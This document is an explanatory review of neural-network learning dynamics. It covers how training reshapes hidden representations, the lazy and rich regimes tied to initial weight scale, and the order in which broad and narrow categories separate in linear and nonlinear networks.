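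In *GenEFT*, Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024) derived nearly the same competition for pairs with equal targets. Their networks learn relations between 30 items, such as whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Each item has its own trainable vector, which a decoder combines with another item's vector to give an answer. Baek and colleagues treat these vectors as interacting particles, which they call "repons". In their equations, the difference between a decoder term and an encoder term also stays constant, and its sign determines whether two repons collide.

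From this they calculate the chance of a collision when the starting values are random. If the starting values of the decoder and the particles have the same spread, the chance is 39 per cent with equal learning rates and 80 per cent when the encoder's rate is 20 times the decoder's. A faster encoder makes collisions more likely because the particles have more time to meet before the decoder flattens.

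Baek and colleagues' supporting experiment does not fit this formula well. They varied the two learning rates and recorded where networks changed from memorising the training data to generalising to unseen pairs. Since the formula contains the ratio of the two rates, this boundary should have a slope of +1 on logarithmic axes. They report a slope of −1 and a rule of thumb that the product of the rates must be below about 10⁻⁷ for networks to generalise. Under that rule, a faster encoder makes generalisation less likely, whereas the formula implies the opposite. The experiment also classified networks by accuracy and did not measure whether the particles collided. It shows that the learning rates matter, but it is weak evidence for the collision theory.

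### Tests on two inputs

Van Rossem and Saxe first tested their theory on networks trained on only two examples. The inputs were the numbers −1 and −0.5, with targets 0.6 and 1.6. Their standard network had 20 fully connected layers of 500 neurons each and used leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that scales negative sums down instead of setting them to zero. They measured the representations halfway through the network.

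Van Rossem and Saxe then changed one feature of the network's design at a time. One network had only two hidden layers, and another had 50 neurons per layer. Others had convolutional layers, connections that skip over layers, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Further versions replaced leaky ReLU with one of four other nonlinear functions or with none. For each network, they fitted the two effective learning rates to the curves of H², P² and q over 6,000 epochs. The theory matched all three curves quite well in every network.

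A model with two adjustable constants might fit any set of simple curves, so as a check, four altered versions of the equations were fitted in the same way. Each had a small change, such as a removed term or a reversed sign. The total squared error for the standard network was 0.92 with the original equations and between 2.99 and 16.61 with the altered ones.

In a harder test, Van Rossem and Saxe used constants fitted in one setting to predict the results in others. They averaged the effective learning rates over 50 training runs with inputs 0.5 apart and targets 1 apart, then trained each architecture on 25 other combinations, with input distances from 0.5 to 1.5 and target distances from 0 to 1. The final distances between representations followed the formula without further fitting, so the constants seem to describe the network itself and not just one pair of examples.

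However, these results come from favourable conditions. Van Rossem and Saxe chose the scale of the starting weights separately for each network so that the data would reshape its representations, and in the final-distance test they discarded runs that did not converge. The experiments show that many architectures can follow the same equations, but not how often networks with ordinary settings do. The theory also gives no way to calculate the effective learning rates from a network's design, so each new architecture needs some training runs before the theory can be used to make predictions.

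### Why the theory works better in later layers

How well the theory fits depends on which hidden layer separates the encoder from the decoder. In the 20-layer network, it was accurate only in the second half of the layers. With small starting weights, each layer brings the two representations closer together. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by a factor G below 1, the squared distance after n layers is roughly Gⁿ times its value at the input. With G = 0.8, it falls to 33 per cent after 5 layers and to 3.5 per cent after 15. Representations in later layers therefore start much closer together, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

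In the later layers, the encoder's fitted effective learning rate rose with depth while the decoder's fell. Van Rossem and Saxe had expected this, because a later split gives the encoder more weights for each gradient step to change, and the decoder fewer. If A_high is close to zero, the formula then implies that two inputs with different targets end up farther apart in later layers. In the early layers, the decoder's rate seemed to rise with depth instead, but the theory fits so poorly there that the fitted values mean little.

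### Tests on handwritten digits

In a real dataset, every input interacts with many others. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with four hidden layers on the whole MNIST training set and followed a randomly chosen 0 and a randomly chosen 1. After they fitted the two constants, the pair's curves had roughly the shapes the theory predicts. They chose 0 and 1 because the two digits look quite different, and report that the fit was slightly worse for digits that look more alike.

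They also compared the theory with their averaged distances between 100 of the images. The formula treats each pair separately, so its predictions may not fit together. Suppose three inputs A, B and C lie on a line at 0, 3 and 4, with equal effective learning rates and A_high = 0. A and B have the same target, and C's target is one unit away. The formula then gives these distances:

| Pair | Input distance | Target distance | Predicted representational distance |
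|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If A and B are at the same point, C cannot be two units from one and one unit from the other. The predictions violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

To reduce this problem, van Rossem and Saxe replaced each pair's prediction with a weighted sum of the predictions for all pairs. The prediction for images k and l has a large weight in the sum for images i and j if the theory places k near i and l near j. They describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary, and it does not guarantee consistent distances.

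The correlation between the theory's predicted distances and the measured distances was 0.703. Excluding pairs of the same digit, which form the diagonal blocks of the table, lowered it to 0.512. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with the theory accounts for about half of the variation in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Much of the agreement comes from the basic prediction that images of the same digit end up close together. If each digit has its own output neuron, as is common, all pairs of different digits have the same target distance. The formula can then distinguish those pairs mainly by how much their pixels differ, which seems to be only part of what determines their final distances. Correlation ignores overall scale, so this test does not show whether the predicted distances are the right size.

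### How well the assumptions hold

Van Rossem and Saxe checked the linear approximation on 1,000 random pairs of MNIST images after 30 epochs of training. They compared the linear term of each map with the next term in its expansion, which measures curvature. The linear term dominated for nearby pairs, but less so as distance increased. This pattern was absent at the start of training but visible after one epoch. The theory is therefore least reliable for distant pairs, which include many of the pairs in the MNIST comparison.

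The theory assumes that the encoder's effective learning rate stays constant throughout training. In a deep network, however, this rate depends on the current weights, as the gradient kernel does. For example, if an encoder consists of two weights in sequence and both grow from 0.5 to 1, its effective learning rate quadruples. The assumption still works well in experiments on some networks with 20 layers, but the derivation does not explain why.

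The theory assumes that the network is expressive, meaning that its architecture doesn't limit how the two maps can change. How expressive the network must be depends on the task. The network with two hidden layers behaved as the theory predicts when trained on only two examples, but on XOR, which has four examples, a network with one hidden layer merged only one of the two pairs that the theory predicts will merge.

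**Assuming no rotation** of the line between the two representations simplifies the equations, but it can change the predicted outcome. Consider a layer with two hidden neurons in which h₂ − h₁ = (1, 0.1). The decoder ignores the first neuron and multiplies the second by 10, so the outputs differ by 1. The targets are equal, the inputs are one unit apart and the effective learning rates are the same. A_high is then 1.01 − 1/1.01, or about 0.02, and the formula predicts a final squared distance of 0.02, which is almost a merger. If the line can turn, however, training with the same linear maps closes the small gap in the second neuron. The outputs then agree, and the representations remain at least one unit apart along the first neuron. The formula can therefore predict a merger when most of the distance lies in directions that the decoder does not use. Baek and colleagues' solution has the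 same weakness because it also keeps the two particles on their original line.

The linear approximation follows the midpoint of the two representations, so they always move by equal amounts in opposite directions relative to that midpoint. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) removes this restriction by centring the approximation on a fixed point. If one representation then moves faster than the other, the representations of two inputs with the same target can first move apart and then merge. Van Rossem and Saxe observed this in recurrent networks, which process sequences one item at a time. It cannot happen in the original equations, because q is never negative when the targets are equal.

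The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but many networks train with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With Adam, the theory did not fit the movement of the two-example network very well, especially early in training. It still predicted the final arrangement well, including on MNIST. This suggests that the argument about nearby points and shared targets applies more widely than the exact equations.

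**Pairs in isolation.** In a dataset of 60,000 images, each image belongs to 59,999 pairs, and the theory has no rule for combining their effects. Van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge that they see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) takes a different approach for linear networks with two layers. It solves for the whole table of dot products between the hidden representations as training proceeds, so it covers all the inputs at once. The squared distance between any two inputs follows from three entries in the table:

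‖h₁ − h₂‖² = h₁ · h₁ + h₂ · h₂ − 2 h₁ · h₂.

Because these distances are between points in an actual set, they always satisfy the triangle inequality. However, the exact solution applies only to linear networks, whereas the two-point theory can also describe nearby pairs in nonlinear networks.

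## Why does the size of the initial weights matter?

Two networks with the same design can fit the same data equally well but end up with very different hidden representations because their random initial weights had different sizes. Researchers call training rich when the data reshape the representations, and lazy when the representations barely move from where they started. Small initial weights usually lead to rich training and large ones to lazy training, though the relative size of the weights in different layers, the network's width and the learning rates also matter.

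### Learning without moving the representations

The earlier two-weight network, with hidden activity h = wx and output f = ah, shows how lazy training is possible. Suppose the input is 1, both weights start at the same value, and the target is 1 above the starting output. If both weights have the same learning rate, they stay equal throughout training.

| Starting weights | Starting output | Target | Final weights | Kernel before | Kernel after |
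|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 101 | 10.05 | 200 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 0.02 | 2.02 |

The hidden activity grows tenfold when the weights start at 0.1, but it needs to grow by only 0.5 per cent when they start at 10, because each weight then magnifies any change in the other.

Large weights have this effect only if the starting output is close enough to the target. If the target in the first row were 1, both weights would have to shrink from 10 to 1. Experimenters often avoid this problem by pairing each neuron with a copy whose output weight has the opposite sign, so that the starting output is zero.

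The name comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Earlier work had found that very wide networks could fit their training data while their weights hardly changed. Chizat and colleagues argued that the cause was the scale of the model and that almost any model could behave this way. For the squared loss, they showed that training is lazy if

(starting error) × (curvature of the output) / (slope of the output)²

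is much smaller than 1, where slope and curvature describe how the output depends on the weights. The value is 0.005 for the first row of the table and 50 for the second. A lazy network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, because its gradient kernel hardly changes.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues repeat one of the original experiments in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They train a network with 200 hidden neurons to copy a network with three, and vary only a constant that multiplies the larger network's output. When the constant is 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons. When it is 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. Chizat and colleagues found that lazy training gave worse results on new data in this kind of task. Image classifiers also became less accurate as they became lazier, and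 ended up no better than some classical linear methods.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, called the opposite case "rich" and worked out the transition between the two for a simple linear network in which each input number has its own hidden neurons. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5. Many pairs of coefficients fit it. Training from very large weights gives the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, (1, 2), while training from very small weights gives those with the smallest sum of absolute values, (0, 2.5). In the second solution, the neurons for the first input number stay close to zero, so two inputs that differ only in that number have almost the same representation.

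If only a few of the input numbers affect the target, say r out of d, the rich solution needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise, while the lazy one needs on the order of d. However, Woodworth and colleagues also found that the starting weights may have to be exponentially small to get close to the rich limit, whereas moderately large weights are enough for the lazy one. Many experiments therefore probably fall between the two limits.

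### Scale and balance

The final-distance formula from the previous section covers both regimes. A_low depends on the input and target distances, while A_high depends on the starting state. The table shows three combinations of the encoder's starting stretch and the decoder's starting slope, for two inputs one unit apart with equal effective learning rates.

| Stretch | Slope | A_high | Squared distance at start | Final, targets one unit apart | Final, equal targets |
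|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the first row, the representations stay near their starting distance whether or not the targets differ. The last row starts with the same output difference, but its decoder is steeper than its encoder, and inputs with equal targets merge. The middle row starts with the largest output difference, yet it ends exactly where a balanced start with tiny weights would. The balance between encoder and decoder therefore matters as well as the overall scale.

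Van Rossem and Saxe say that the final squared distance approaches A_high when the weights are large. This can be true only if A_high is positive, but in their own model of random initial weights, it is negative half the time. Their model does show clearly why small weights give more consistent results. As the weights shrink, the random variation in A_high disappears, and every run ends at the distance set by the data.

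Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study the same balance. Their conserved quantity is A_high multiplied by a negative constant. They call a start "upstream" if it makes the earlier layer learn faster and "downstream" if it makes the later layer learn faster. In ReLU networks with small overall scale, an upstream start gave the lowest error on new data, and a downstream start could make training lazy despite the small scale. In linear networks, however, they found that rapid rich learning required a balanced start.

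This difference arises partly because they measure laziness by change in the gradient kernel. If the two-weight network starts with a decoder weight of 10 and an encoder weight of 0.01, and the target is 1, training raises the hidden activity tenfold, to about 0.1, but the kernel only goes from 100.00 to 100.02. This counts as lazy training by the kernel measure, even though the representation has changed a great deal. In a ReLU network, large changes in the encoder also alter which neurons are active for which inputs, so the kernel changes too. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), which solves two-layer linear networks exactly, likewise finds a lazy regime with structure that helps the network transfer to new tasks.

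### Where the formula stops working

In their 20-layer network with two training examples, Van Rossem and Saxe varied the gain, a number that multiplies the random starting weights in every layer. Raising the gain from 0.9 to 1.4 makes the starting output thousands of times more sensitive to the input, because the effect compounds over the layers.

At a gain of 0.9, the loss and the distance between the representations both plateaued before changing quickly. The equations predict this, since all their rates of change are small when the starting distances are small. At higher gains, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell from the start. At 1.4, the theory no longer matched the network because the representations started too far apart for the linear approximation to hold. The theory can therefore describe mildly lazy training but not the extreme case.

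The XOR task tests the formula on four inputs. The network has to answer 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Using effective learning rates fitted on the two-example task, the theory predicts that both pairs with equal answers will merge at small weights and stay apart at large ones. The 20-layer network did this. (The largest starting weights required a learning rate five million times smaller than the smallest ones.)

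The network with a single hidden layer merged only one pair of inputs because its architecture cannot merge both pairs and still solve the task. Leaky ReLU never gives the same output for two different sums, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) can merge only if each neuron's two input weights add up to zero. The other two inputs can merge only if each neuron's two weights are equal. Both conditions hold only when all these weights are zero, which gives all four inputs the same representation. A deeper encoder does not have this restriction.

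### Two contexts and an irrelevant feature

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) gave a network images of a blurred blob and a signal indicating one of two contexts. The network had to report the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. It had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the scale of its initial weights was between 0.01 and 3.

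With the largest initial weights, the hidden layer kept the full grid of positions in both contexts. With the smallest, it compressed each grid along the irrelevant direction and represented the relevant positions of the two contexts along perpendicular directions. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks handled noisy images better. Rich networks needed three directions in the hidden space to keep full accuracy, compared with eight for lazy networks. Changing the learning rate did not remove these differences.

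The same study scanned the brains of people who judged pictures of trees by leaf density in one context and branch density in the other. Activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex resembled the rich pattern. Recordings from two monkeys were less clear, with strong support in only one.

The final-distance formula predicts the squeezing, because two blobs that differ only in the irrelevant position have the same target. Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the task with 1,800 images and a five-layer network that used a different nonlinear function, tanh. Each context collapsed to a line with a gain of 0.5 and remained a square with a gain of 2.

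The formula predicts a single line at small weights, since images from different contexts can also share a target. The single line appeared only when they lowered the gain to 0.275. Their explanation is that the context signal makes images from different contexts more different as inputs, so their representations take longer to merge.

### Width and learning rates

A very wide network can train lazily even if none of its weights is large, because each neuron has to change only slightly. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) compares two ways of scaling a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Each output weight is about 1/√n in size in the neural tangent scaling and about 1/n in the mean-field scaling, where the learning rate also grows in proportion to n. The table gives rough sizes for 10,000 neurons.

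| Quantity | Neural tangent scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| One output weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in one neuron's activity | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resulting change in the output, per neuron | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Resulting change in the output, all neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the representation at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Distance the representation moves | 1 | 100 |

The output changes by the same amount in both cases, but the representation moves by 1 per cent of its length under the neural tangent scaling and by its whole length under the other. As n grows, the movement under the neural tangent scaling becomes negligible.

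Yang and Hu prove that, for a broad family of scalings, every usable infinite-width limit either changes the last hidden layer's representations or trains with a fixed kernel, but never both. Standard settings lead to the fixed kernel because the learning rate must shrink as the network widens to keep the output from diverging. The result applies to infinite width, and ordinary finite-width networks do learn features. The proof also assumes particular nonlinear functions and a training time that does not grow with width.

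Their alternative, the maximal update parametrisation or μP, rescales the first and last layers so that all layers can learn features at any width. In a test on word representations, μP networks separated US city names from state names more clearly as width increased, while the representations in the neural tangent limit were essentially random. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compared scalings in three-layer networks. Standard scaling kept the features close to their initial values. Another scaling moved them but made them increasingly alike, and only μP produced features that were both new and diverse.

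### Recognising sameness

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, tested whether a network can learn a relation that applies to objects it has never seen. They trained the network to decide whether two symbols, each a random list of d numbers, were the same. Training used a limited set of symbols, and testing used new ones.

They first worked out a solution by hand. Each hidden neuron has one set of weights for each symbol. If the two sets are exact opposites, any two identical symbols cancel and the neuron's response is zero. Such neurons can serve as evidence for "different", and neurons with two equal sets as evidence for "same". This always gives the right answer for identical symbols. For different symbols, both types respond equally strongly on average, so the evidence for "different" needs a larger output weight. In their four-neuron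 version, making that weight ρ times as large gives the right answer for different symbols with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50 per cent for ρ = 1 and 94 per cent for ρ = 10.

Networks trained in the rich regime developed weights of this kind. They learned the relation from few symbols, and their accuracy did not depend on d. Lazy networks could also solve the task, but they needed many more symbols, up to a number proportional to d². Making the symbols ten times as long could require a hundred times as many of them, even though length does not affect whether they match. Tong and Pehlevan found the same advantage for rich training in tasks with images.

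### More than two regimes

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that "rich" covers several different kinds of change. They measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds of points that represent each class. Their measure, manifold capacity, is approximately

(1 + 1/R²) / D,

where R is the radius of a typical cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is the number of directions in which it spreads. A radius of 1 and a dimension of 10 give a capacity of 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and so does reducing the dimension to 4, so two networks can reach the same capacity with quite different geometries.

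Both changes occurred in two-layer networks. As training became richer, the clouds at first shrank in radius and dimension. With still richer training, the radius grew again while the dimension kept falling.

The starting representations also matter. In recurrent networks, Chou and colleagues varied the rank of the starting weights, which is the number of independent directions they use. Low-rank networks started with less useful representations and changed more, but they reached about the same capacity as high-rank ones. If we measured only the amount of change, we would classify the low-rank networks as richer, even though they had only caught up.

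Richer training isn't always better either. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then trained only a new linear output layer to recognise the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new classes rose as training became richer but dropped sharply at the richest settings, even though accuracy on the original classes kept improving. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that intermediate regimes generalise best on some tasks.

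## In what order do groups of inputs separate?

When training starts from small weights, broad groups of inputs usually separate before narrower ones. For example, a network that learns facts about living things first develops different representations for animals and plants, and only later for birds and fish. Researchers call this progressive differentiation. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out how a linear network with two layers of weights changes throughout training. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), they used this solution to explain progressive differentiation.

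### Four items and seven properties

Suppose a network has to list the properties of four living things.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs are one-hot, so each item has its own input neuron, set to 1 for that item and 0 for the others. All the inputs are therefore equally far apart, and only the properties make a canary more like a salmon than like an oak.

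Learning depends on the input-output correlations. To compute them, we multiply each property's value by each input neuron's value and add up the products over the four items. With one-hot inputs, this gives the table above.

A singular value decomposition splits such a table into a sum of simple patterns, or modes. Each mode links a set of weights on the items with a set of weights on the properties. Its singular value, or strength, measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. Here the strengths follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with its partner and one with each of the other two items.

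| Mode | Weights on canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | √(3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 2.65 |
| Animals versus plants | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | √(3 + 2 − 1 − 1) = 1.73 |
| Canary versus salmon | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | √(3 − 2) = 1 |
| Oak versus rose | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | √(3 − 2) = 1 |

The broader distinction is stronger because it involves more items. Saxe and colleagues found the same ordering in larger artificial datasets, where items inherit properties down the branches of a family tree, with occasional mutations. Natural language seems to have a similar structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) shows that words with closely related meanings appear together more often, and that this makes the broadest distinctions the strongest. In word vectors and in the output vectors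 of the language model Gemma 2B, the split between animals and plants accounts for more of the variation than the split between birds and fish. These results come from fully trained models, so they don't show which split developed first.

### An S-shaped curve for each mode

For each mode, the linear network behaves like the two-weight network in earlier sections. One weight, w₁, belongs to the encoder and the other, w₂, to the decoder. Their product, a, measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and training ends when a equals the mode's strength, s. Each weight's gradient contains the other weight, so

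τ dw₁/dt = w₂ (s − w₁w₂)

τ dw₂/dt = w₁ (s − w₁w₂)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant, much like the conserved quantity in the two-point theory. In a balanced network, where this difference is zero, the equations reduce to τ da/dt = 2a(s − a). The solution is

a(t) = s · exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first because both weights are small, then quickly, and then slowly again as a approaches s. The rise from a small value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

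A network with only one layer of weights has no such order. If its weights start at zero, each mode follows s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), where s is the mode's strength. Every mode therefore reaches half its final value after 0.69τ, regardless of its strength.

The solution assumes a small learning rate, uncorrelated inputs and starting weights that already line up with the modes. Random weights don't line up this way, but the equations contain a repulsion between modes that makes the modes independent of one another. Simulations that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, with some delay.

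### When the items separate

Apart from an arbitrary rotation, each mode supplies one coordinate of the hidden representation. An item's coordinate is √a times its weight in that mode. The squared distances in the example are therefore

canary to oak = a(animals versus plants) + ½ a(canary versus salmon) + ½ a(oak versus rose)

canary to salmon = 2 a(canary versus salmon).

The next table shows the values when a starts at one millionth for every mode. Time is in units of τ.

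| Time | a, common to all | a, animals versus plants | a, canary versus salmon | Squared distance, canary to oak | Squared distance, canary to salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 1.65 | 0.02 | 1.67 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 0.55 | 2.28 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 2.73 | 2.00 |

At time 3, all four representations have moved a long way, but in the same direction, so they are still almost at the same point. By time 5 the canary has separated from the oak but hardly at all from the salmon. With even smaller starting weights, the canary-oak value reaches 1.73 while the canary-salmon value is still close to 0. (The two-point theory, which treats each pair alone, predicts final values of 2.83 and 2, close to the exact 2.73 and 2.)

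A small hidden layer can stop this process early. Saxe and colleagues show that a layer with fewer neurons than there are modes learns only the strongest modes. With two hidden neurons, the network in the example would separate animals from plants, but the canary and the salmon would keep the same representation however long it trained.

### Plateaus and temporary errors

The loss in the example is half the sum of the squared gaps between a and s. It starts at 6, falls to 2.5 when the network learns the common mode, to 1 when it learns animals versus plants, and to 0 when it learns the last two modes. The loss plateaus between these drops. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus but don't change how long the drops take, so learning looks more abrupt.

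On a plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions.

Learning the modes one at a time also produces temporary errors. The network's output for "flies" is a sum of contributions from the modes.

| Modes learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| And animals versus plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
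| And the last two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For each item, the network outputs the average for the group it has so far assigned the item to. One item in four can fly, and so can one animal in two, so the output for whether a salmon can fly rises to 0.5 before it returns to 0. This happens even though no training example pairs salmon with flying. The total error still falls throughout, because the gains on other items and properties outweigh this mistake. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, and prove that a network with one layer of weights never makes these errors.

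The pattern in the first row of the table, where every item gets the same answer, also appears in other networks. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, show that adding biases to a linear network strengthens the common mode. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with properties arranged in a hierarchy, and these networks also began by giving roughly the average output for every image. Networks without biases did the same because images of different digits overlap. Giving each digit its own part of a larger image removed the overlap, and this early phase disappeared. People who learned over three days which plants belonged to which planets made a similar mistake at first, choosing the most widely shared plants too often.

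### A race between pathways

In many networks, different inputs activate different parts of the network. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) extends the linear theory to these cases with gated networks. A gate switches a part of the network on or off for each input, and the active parts are linear. The gradient for a weight is a sum with one term for each active pathway through it. Other things being equal, a weight that many pathways share receives a larger gradient and learns faster.

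Their main example has seven input domains and seven output domains, which could stand for different senses and different tasks. The same four items can be presented through any input domain, and the network must produce their properties in any output domain. Each pairing of an input domain with an output domain is a route, and all routes pass through the same hidden layers. The researchers trained the network on 28 of the 49 routes. Four of the trained routes used the weights leading out of each input domain, while all 28 used the weights between the two hidden layers. After training, an item had the same hidden representation whichever input domain it came from, and the network also gave correct answers on the 21 untrained routes.

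The network could also have fitted the training data by using a separate hidden pathway for each route. With ten domains on each side and all 100 routes trained, the equations show that the hidden weights learn 100 times faster when all routes share them than when each route has its own, and the outer weights learn 10 times faster. If both kinds of pathway exist in one network, the shared one removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown. Broad distinctions have the same advantage in the four-item example, since all four items contribute to learning animals versus plants but only two contribute to learning canary versus salmon.

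Whether the shared pathway learns fastest depends on how many of the routes between input and output domains the network is trained on. In simulations, it reliably did so once each input domain was trained with about 40 per cent of the output domains. Gated networks trained on rotated digits and photographs reached near-perfect performance on new routes at about the same proportion. With large initial weights, they learned the trained routes but failed on the others.

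The researchers set the gates by hand, so the theory doesn't explain how a network would learn them. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) address this for ReLU networks, whose neurons act as their own gates. They gave a small ReLU network a task that it could solve with either a straight boundary between the two answers or a more complex one. Its loss followed that of whichever gated network learned faster, the one with the straight boundary or the one with the complex boundary. As the gap between the two groups of points narrowed, the ReLU network switched to the complex boundary well before the straight one stopped working.

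In a second task, the network had to report an item's properties in one of three contexts. Some hidden neurons were active in all three contexts and the rest were active in two, so none specialised in a single context. With four or five contexts, the second group was active in all but one. Jarvis and colleagues note that their method is informative only if a few pathways can describe the network, which may not be true of large networks.

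### Evidence from nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their solution with a tanh network trained on 32 items arranged in a five-level tree. The modes developed in the same order and at similar times in both, though the researchers warned that the match probably depends on the task.

The most detailed evidence from image classifiers comes from Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*. They trained standard networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and grouped the predictions into animals, artefacts and everything else. A prediction counted as correct if it fell in the right group, even if the exact class was wrong. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, needed 6 epochs to reach 95 per cent of its final accuracy on these groups. When the classes were split at random into three groups of the same sizes, it needed 64 epochs. Guessing would be equally accurate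 for both groupings, so the difference must come from the meaning of the groups. They found the same pattern in three other architectures, on a smaller set of photographs and in a language model trained to classify texts.

Every pair of ImageNet classes has the same target distance, so the labels contain no hierarchy and the grouping must come from the images. The linear theory can account for this too. If we swap the inputs and outputs in the four-item example, so that the network receives the seven properties and outputs the item's name, the strengths of the modes stay the same. The inputs are now correlated, but in the version of the equation that Rubruck and colleagues use for such inputs, the exponent still depends only on the mode's strength. Animals therefore still separate from plants first, and the final distances between representations stay the same.

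These accuracy figures describe outputs, but Malashin and colleagues also compared distances between classes in the hidden layers with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. In the top layers, the correlation between the two rose steeply in the first five epochs, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. This is consistent with the network first arranging classes by broad category and later moving every class away from the others. However, they measured distances in a transformed version of the representations, because ordinary Euclidean distances did not show classes becoming more distinct over time. The evidence that coarse groups separate first is therefore stronger for outputs than for representational distance as defined here.

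Mathematicians have made some progress in explaining why nonlinear networks learn in stages. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the idea of moving between saddle points to convolutional and attention-based networks, which first learn solutions that need only a few hidden units. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study how deep ReLU networks with small weights leave the first saddle point. Along the fastest way out, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), no one had yet proved that deep networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

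### When the order fails

A broad distinction is learned before a finer one only if it is stronger. Suppose we add two properties to the four-item example, each equal to 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. The strength of canary versus salmon rises from 1 to 2.24, above the 1.73 for animals versus plants, so the canary and salmon now separate from each other before the animals separate from the plants. Saxe and colleagues suggest that properties with opposite values like these could explain why people often learn names such as "bird" faster than either "animal" or "robin".

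The order also depends on the training method. Muon, a method used for large models such as DeepSeek-V4, gives every direction in a weight update the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version in linear networks. In this version, all modes grow at the same speed, so the weakest ones finish growing first. In the four-item example, the canary's squared distances from the salmon and the oak would grow at the same rate until both reached 2, and then only the distance from the oak would keep growing, to a squared value of 2.73.

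Dragutinović and colleagues tested the simplified Muon on a version of the routing task from *The Neural Race Reduction*, with 14 of 49 routes trained. Ordinary gradient descent learned a shared representation and solved the other 35 routes, even though the trained share was well below 40 per cent. The simplified Muon fitted the trained routes perfectly but failed on the rest.

Learning the strongest pattern first can also be a disadvantage. In another experiment, each image of a digit contained a pixel whose position revealed which digit it was. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did, and did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, it was the stronger pattern, and Muon did better.

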